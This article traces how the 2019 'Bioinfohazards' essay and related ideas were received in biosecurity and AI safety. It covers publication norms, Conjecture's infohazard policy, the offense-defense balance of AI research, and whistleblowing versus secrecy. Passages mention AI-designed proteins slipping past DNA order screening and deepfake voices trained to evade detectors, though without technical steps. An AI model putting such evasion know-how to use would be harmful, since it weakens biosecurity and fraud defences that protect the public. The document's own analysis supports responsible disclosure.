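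The worry in this case was that accurate criticism might damage public trust and lead people to ignore good advice along with bad. That could do harm without anyone building or releasing anything. The case fits Bostrom's definition of an information hazard but doesn't fit any of the essay's categories very well. Spiracular later discussed a similar problem with masks, which worked but were in short supply. Telling the public that masks worked could have left medical staff without any, but Spiracular thought the World Health Organization had destroyed trust in itself by being less than honest about this.

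By the end of 2020 LessWrong had begun reviewing posts from 2019, a process in which readers nominate, discuss and vote on those they think have lasting value. One reader nominated the essay, calling the pandemic a "warning shot" that had made it important in retrospect. Another reader, who regretted having ignored biological risk before 2020, thought the essay's warning about unexplained censorship looked prescient now that conspiracy theories were everywhere. This reader also found the essay's categories clearer than Lewis's article, though some of Lewis's examples were more vivid.

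In January 2021 the LessWrong user Bird Concept also asked readers, in *Bird Concept's 2019 Reviews*, how likely two of the essay's conclusions were to be true. Readers gave a median probability of 91 per cent that biosecurity against catastrophic risks had been underfunded and underdiscussed in 2019, and none of the 21 answers was below 50. They gave a median of 82 per cent that effective altruists had sometimes been too quick to turn discussions of biology into discussions of information hazards, but the 17 answers ranged from 25 to 96.

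These numbers are weak evidence because the respondents chose themselves, Spiracular was one of them, and the word "sometimes" makes the second claim easy to accept. Without Spiracular's answer, the median falls to about 79. The difference between the two questions is more informative. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, gave 99 per cent to the claim about funding and discussion but only 50 to the claim about shutting discussions down. A person can think the world neglects biosecurity without blaming that on talk of infohazards, which is close to what Lewis had argued.

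The pandemic was also consistent with Lewis's view. He had said that experts already knew of many good measures but struggled to get institutions to adopt them, which would leave a country badly prepared even if its experts were excellent. Despite greater interest in the subject, "Bioinfohazards" did not finish in the top fifteen of the *2019 Review*, in which 88 people voted on 116 posts. The results appeared in February 2021.

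### The dispute in 2023

The complaint about silence continued into 2023, when a post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the community's handling of infohazards was damaging its judgment. The post said that junior people deferred to senior ones without fully understanding their reasons and had few chances to learn from them, so the community could misjudge the biological risks it most wanted to prevent. It accepted that some caution was legitimate, but contrasted the lack of open debate with the lively online discussion of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

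Lewis had given a reason in 2019 to be careful with that comparison. Biosecurity has an older profession with its own meetings, journals and political relationships, so an online forum shows only a small part of the discussion. But this does little to help junior people who cannot get into the meetings, and Lewis's advice to build knowledge and contacts takes years to follow.

Deference reduces the unilateralist's curse. If ten researchers each have a 10 per cent chance of error, the chance of a harmful publication falls from about 65 per cent to 10 per cent when nine defer to the tenth. But the nine also adopt the tenth's mistakes. If that person wrongly recommends silence, nobody else understands the reasons well enough to object, and the unnecessary silence can last for years.

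The 2023 post linked to a guidance document that leaned towards caution. The document cites a 2004 article in *The Atlantic* about files on an al-Qaeda computer. In a file from 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, wrote that they had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because their enemies kept expressing concern about how easily people could make them. This is a good real example of an idea reaching a bad actor in this way, which "Bioinfohazards" lacked. It is also an example of an attention hazard, since the weapons were already well known.

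The memo shows that public warnings can interest terrorists in a weapon, but al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack, so it doesn't show that interest is enough to make one. The memo supports Lewis's view that general ideas can be hazardous, and is also consistent with the essay's claim that missing practical knowledge has held terrorists back. Junior researchers can read the memo and judge it themselves, so in this case at least, a senior person who wants them to be careful can explain why without revealing anything dangerous.

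## Use of the post and its ideas in AI safety, 2019 to 2026

"Bioinfohazards" mentions AI only once, but on the day it came out, somebody cited it in a LessWrong debate about whether researchers who expected very capable AI soon should explain their reasons in public. One participant thought some of the reasons might be dangerous to share. For example, if a researcher expects fast progress because two technologies would work well together, saying so may prompt someone to combine them. Another replied that people who rely on private forecasts are more likely to be wrong, because the forecasts go uncriticized, and that everyone else wastes time working out the same arguments.

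A commenter who defended some secrecy recommended "Bioinfohazards" for its account of the pros and cons, and added that a strategy can reveal unstated technical facts. The commenter's example was the American Space Shuttle. The official case for it made no economic sense, so the Soviets inferred that it must have a secret use and built a copy.

Nonlinear made fuller use of the essay in a reading list on information hazards, which it compiled for its staff before launching projects and then published for people in "biorisk or AI safety". Nonlinear gave "Bioinfohazards" a priority of 9 out of 10 on the list and praised its examples. The accompanying summary covers the essay's categories but omits one of the five risks of secrecy, that outsiders cannot stop dangerous work they have not heard about. Corey Wood, who did the research as an intern, also noted a biologist's view that biology needs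 more secrecy than nuclear technology because it can spread faster. Wood asked where AI would fall on that scale but did not answer.

The list shows that people interested in AI safety read and recommended the essay, but not that it changed any decision about publication. LessWrong's record of pages that link to the essay includes only one discussion of AI, the 2019 debate. The record omits Nonlinear's link to the Effective Altruism Forum copy, so it may omit other uses too.

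### Whether publication helps defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) considered a similar problem in AI four months after "Bioinfohazards". Shevlane and Dafoe cite Bostrom's typology and the study by Lewis and colleagues, and they thank Lewis for comments, but they do not cite the post. The similarity therefore more likely comes from shared sources than from borrowing.

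Their starting point was GPT-2, a program that could write plausible text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called its gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding was futile. One of them objected that in computer security, people who find flaws often wait only about a month before publishing.

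Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had borrowed too freely. They considered separately how publication affects attackers and how it affects defenders. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication helps them most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where attackers are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Which attackers fall in this zone also depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight may help a skilled group that had nearly found it, while finished code helps people who could not have written it themselves.

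The benefit to defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many more people will work on it, whether a fix exists, and how easily the fix can spread. These factors favor defenders in software, where a programmer can often repair a flaw within weeks and computers then install the repair automatically.

AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are much harder to fix than software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice. Detection software might help, but it could require surveillance of calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also train their systems to evade it. Publication may give defenders little, because big technology companies often have to provide the defence and may be able to make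 the relevant discoveries themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded from this that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. The argument is weaker for AI that attacks software, since defenders can repair the software. They considered only security, and not other factors such as scientific progress and the public's ability to hold laboratories to account, so they did not offer the result as a complete case for secrecy.

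Crawford and colleagues include those wider drawbacks but provide no way to compare them with the risks of sharing. Shevlane and Dafoe make a narrower comparison more carefully. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that a fact would soon become public anyway. "Bioinfohazards" invites them to consider how soon, but Shevlane and Dafoe think they should ignore the chance that another group will publish the same result, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise ten laboratories could each publish because they expect the other nine to. This is a good reason to write shared rules, but a laboratory that holds back alone may delay a result by only a few weeks.

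In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest that researchers can sometimes remove the danger from careless users by fixing the technology before publishing, for example by delaying a text generator until it stops producing offensive material. Malicious users are harder to deal with this way, because the technology is doing what they want.

### Vanessa Kosoy's call for a policy

In September 2020 Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, asked colleagues on the Alignment Forum to agree on which results to publish and what to do with the rest. Neither her post nor its comments mention "Bioinfohazards", though one commenter recommended Michael Aird's article on information hazards.

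Kosoy wanted guidelines because work meant to make AI safer sometimes also shows how to make it more powerful. She thought researchers should usually avoid starting work they could not publish, much as Lewis and colleagues had advised biologists. She also expected the right amount of secrecy to change. She thought most results should be public while no single group could build safe advanced AI alone, but that a group close to doing so would have more reason to keep its results secret.

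One reply suggested comparing a result's effect on safety with its effect on AI capabilities. Suppose the outcome depends on how much alignment research exists when AI reaches a dangerous level of capability, and the field adds 10 units of capability and 1 unit of alignment a year. A result that adds *c* units of capability brings the dangerous level forward by *c*/10 years, so the field loses *c*/10 units of alignment research. If the result also adds *a* units of alignment, its net effect is *a* − *c*/10. Publishing a result that adds 2 units of capability therefore gains 0.3 units of alignment if the result also adds 0.5, but loses 0.1 if it adds only 0.1.

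The rule is to publish when a result's ratio of alignment progress (*a*) to capability progress (*c*) is higher than the field's average. Kosoy pointed out that researchers should count their own future work in that average, so a group whose results are usually excellent for safety might hold back one that was only slightly better than everybody else's. However, *a* and *c* have no real units, and people who disagree about whether a result is dangerous will also disagree about both values.

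Another commenter proposed releasing some results under a pseudonym and without publicity, as a middle course between publishing and secrecy. Crawford and colleagues had mentioned a similar option, publishing in an obscure subfield. A third commenter warned that software might one day identify the writers by their style, which would draw attention to the papers they had wanted people to overlook.

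The sharpest disagreement was over who should take part. One commenter thought any rules needed the support of the wider AI research community, since they would affect its work. Kosoy replied that she wanted to withhold information from exactly that community, because she thought most of its work was harmful. This is an important difference from biosecurity, where biologists mostly worry that a result will reach terrorists or hostile governments. Kosoy was worried about respectable colleagues at universities and companies. "Bioinfohazards" would class them as careless actors, although many of them would reject the description.

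### Conjecture's policy

*Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), from the AI safety research company Conjecture, came close to what Kosoy had asked for, and Conjecture thanked Kosoy, among others, for comments. Conjecture published the policy partly so that others could hold the company to it. The policy says that people had written a lot on the subject but had seldom produced rules that an organisation could follow. It does not mention "Bioinfohazards", so the similarities between the two are not evidence of influence.

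A new project at Conjecture starts with a conversation between its leader and the infohazard coordinator. They discuss what the project covers, where information about it already exists, who knows about it and who should know. They then classify it as secret, private or public. Employees may discuss a secret project only with individuals on a written list, and a private project only with members of certain groups, such as another alignment organisation. They may discuss a public project with anyone, but Conjecture asks them to use discretion. Anybody can ask for a project to start as secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal.

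Each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and which facts they may share more widely. A member who wants to add a person to a secret project first asks the leader and then gives the rest of the group a chance to object. The coordinator settles any dispute and can veto even a unanimous decision.

At Conjecture, reducing secrecy is harder than imposing it. A secret project can become private only if the coordinator and every member agree. A private project can become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Conjecture dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose, and the coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate. The coordinator was Connor Leahy, the founder and chief executive, though a deputy would judge any accusation against him.

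Conjecture justified the short lists with the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. If each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent. With five people it is about 77 per cent. As with the curse, the calculation assumes that people leak secrets independently of one another.

The policy covers only information that could speed the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). The first three of Conjecture's five examples are code, techniques and theories that make AI systems faster to train. The main worry is that companies will use them without restraint, which fits careless actors better than bad actors, since the companies need not want to hurt anyone. The other two examples are attention hazards. Employees must not reveal that Conjecture has used,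 or is even interested in, a published technique for faster training, because that could draw other people's attention to the technique.

"Bioinfohazards" lists siloing as a danger of secrecy, but Conjecture uses it as a safeguard. A coordinator who can see every project reduces the danger, but has a great deal to understand and nobody to discuss it all with. A LessWrong reader of Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* raised this problem and suggested that at least two people should know everything. The reader also expected long delays while researchers waited for the coordinator or outside advisers to reply.

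Another reader noticed that secrecy becomes harder to relax as more people learn the secret, because all of them must agree to the change. If each member of a ten-person project has an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting to a change that would do more good than harm, the change has about a 35 per cent chance of going through. Bostrom and colleagues had warned about this effect of requiring unanimity. Conjecture may have accepted the effect deliberately, since it wanted a policy that leaned towards caution.

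Another complaint was that Conjecture described a process but said little about what counts as hazardous. Its five examples all concern faster training, and the coordinator and project leaders must judge most other cases themselves. Conjecture's practice scenarios give some guidance. For instance, an employee who thinks an experiment is very unlikely to improve capabilities, and likely to help alignment, can discuss it normally. But project leaders would still need a number for "very unlikely", or at least some shared examples, to treat similar experiments alike.

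It is unclear whether the policy is still in force. Conjecture has kept it on its website, with Leahy still named as coordinator. But according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he was chief executive only until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI. The policy names three successors, and Conjecture planned to review it every quarter, so it may have changed privately. One early reader asked for a progress report after six months but recognised that the policy might make one difficult to write.

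### Secrecy without feedback

*Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) is a critique by someone who had worked at Conjecture, though it names no organisation. The writer came to AI safety convinced that some ideas should stay secret, and still thought so about something like a new way to train AI a hundred times faster. But the writer had often heard people call an idea extremely hazardous, then learned what it was and recognised it from papers that had been public for years. Few people used these ideas, usually because they had produced mixed results.

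The writer thought secrecy made this mistake likely because people who believe they have found something dangerous do not test it or search the literature thoroughly, and nobody else can tell them they are wrong. They also gain status by claiming to know something too powerful to share. Conjecture had tried to prevent this by stating that access to secrets was not a sign of rank and that junior engineers might know things their seniors did not. In the writer's experience, people gained status from knowing secrets anyway.

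The botulinum case gives the critique some support, because secrecy kept out the laboratories best able to find the mistake. But it is one case from another field, and the critique is based on personal observation, without a count of how many supposed hazards turned out to be harmless.

The proposed remedy was a strict test for calling an idea an infohazard. It required strong evidence that the idea improves capabilities more than a typical paper at a leading AI conference, that it works in real systems at scale, and that AI researchers do not already know it. The idea should also have no particular value for safety. This test would address the complaint that Conjecture had no clear criterion and stop people from hiding untested hunches.

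It would also let through some ideas that deserve caution. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that an early part of an important technology may do nothing impressive until somebody invents the other parts. The speaker matters too, because a speculative idea that might attract no interest coming from an unknown person could start a new line of work if a famous researcher presented it in a conference speech. The fourth condition also seems too generous, since even a slight benefit to safety would excuse publishing a result that greatly increased capabilities.

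In December 2023, by contrast, Thane Ruthenis proposed on LessWrong that people should not spread an idea if another alignment researcher thinks it is dangerous, even if they think the idea is wrong or trivial. This rule resembles the conformity that Bostrom and colleagues recommend so that the least worried person does not decide for everyone. But if people exaggerate how dangerous their own ideas are, as the 2023 critique reports, Ruthenis's rule would also keep others from spreading ideas whose danger is exaggerated.

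### Restricted data in *Science*

The essay's categories also help with a recent case, although there is no sign that the people involved used them. In October 2025 *Science* published a paper by Microsoft researchers and colleagues on AI-designed proteins and the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The researchers had found a weakness in the screening and worked with the software's developers on improvements before publishing. They put the sensitive data under tiered access, which gives readers more or less material depending on their need and trustworthiness. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, handles access requests.

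In the terms of "Bioinfohazards", this keeps implementation details from bad and careless actors but makes the idea public. Anyone can learn from the paper that AI could help people get past the screening, so some attention hazard remains. The benefit is that suppliers and governments learn they need better screening, and other scientists can study the problem.

The AI in this case is new, but the defence resembles the one for software vulnerabilities, which Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted with most AI misuse. A limited number of companies screen DNA orders, and developers can update the screening software, so a period of private warning before publication is more useful here than it would have been against faked voices.

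The arrangement also solved a problem from the bird flu dispute, when no agency would agree to pass withheld details to the researchers who needed them. Here an organisation had agreed to do so before publication. Tiered access could also have helped with the botulinum toxin, because other laboratories could have obtained the sequence and checked the claim. It still disadvantages the people "Bioinfohazards" aimed to attract, since a talented newcomer with no institution may find it hard to prove either need or trustworthiness.

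### Secrecy and outside checks

The risk of secrecy that Nonlinear's summary left out applies to AI companies as much as to biology laboratories. Crawford and colleagues thought that a world without whistleblowers would probably be more dangerous, but companies also have legitimate reasons to restrict what staff tell outsiders.

The two can conflict. Suppose an AI company fires a safety researcher for telling an outside evaluator about a confidential project. The company says the researcher broke its rules on sensitive information, and the researcher says that informing evaluators was part of the job.

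Outsiders could not tell whose account was correct without knowing what the researcher shared and what the rules allowed. The essay's argument does not depend on the answer, because even if the researcher broke a reasonable rule, colleagues who are unsure where the limits are may tell evaluators less afterwards. If the company's account is correct, it can reduce this effect by stating clearly what staff may tell evaluators. Clearer rules would not be enough if the researcher's account is correct, because the company would then be punishing the kind of contact that lets outsiders check its work.

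According to the 2023 critique, organisations could use infohazard norms against whistleblowers. A rule about "sensitive information" could make this easier, since the phrase can also cover commercial secrets that pose no danger to anyone outside the organisation.

Conjecture's policy shows how hard it is to write a rule that avoids the problem. Outsiders can be on the list for a secret project, and Conjecture promises not to dismiss people for raising concerns in good faith, except after a particularly egregious disclosure. But an employee needs approval from inside the company to show a secret project to an outside evaluator, and the coordinator has the final say. An employee with concerns about how the company's leaders are running the project therefore has to ask those leaders for permission to report them.
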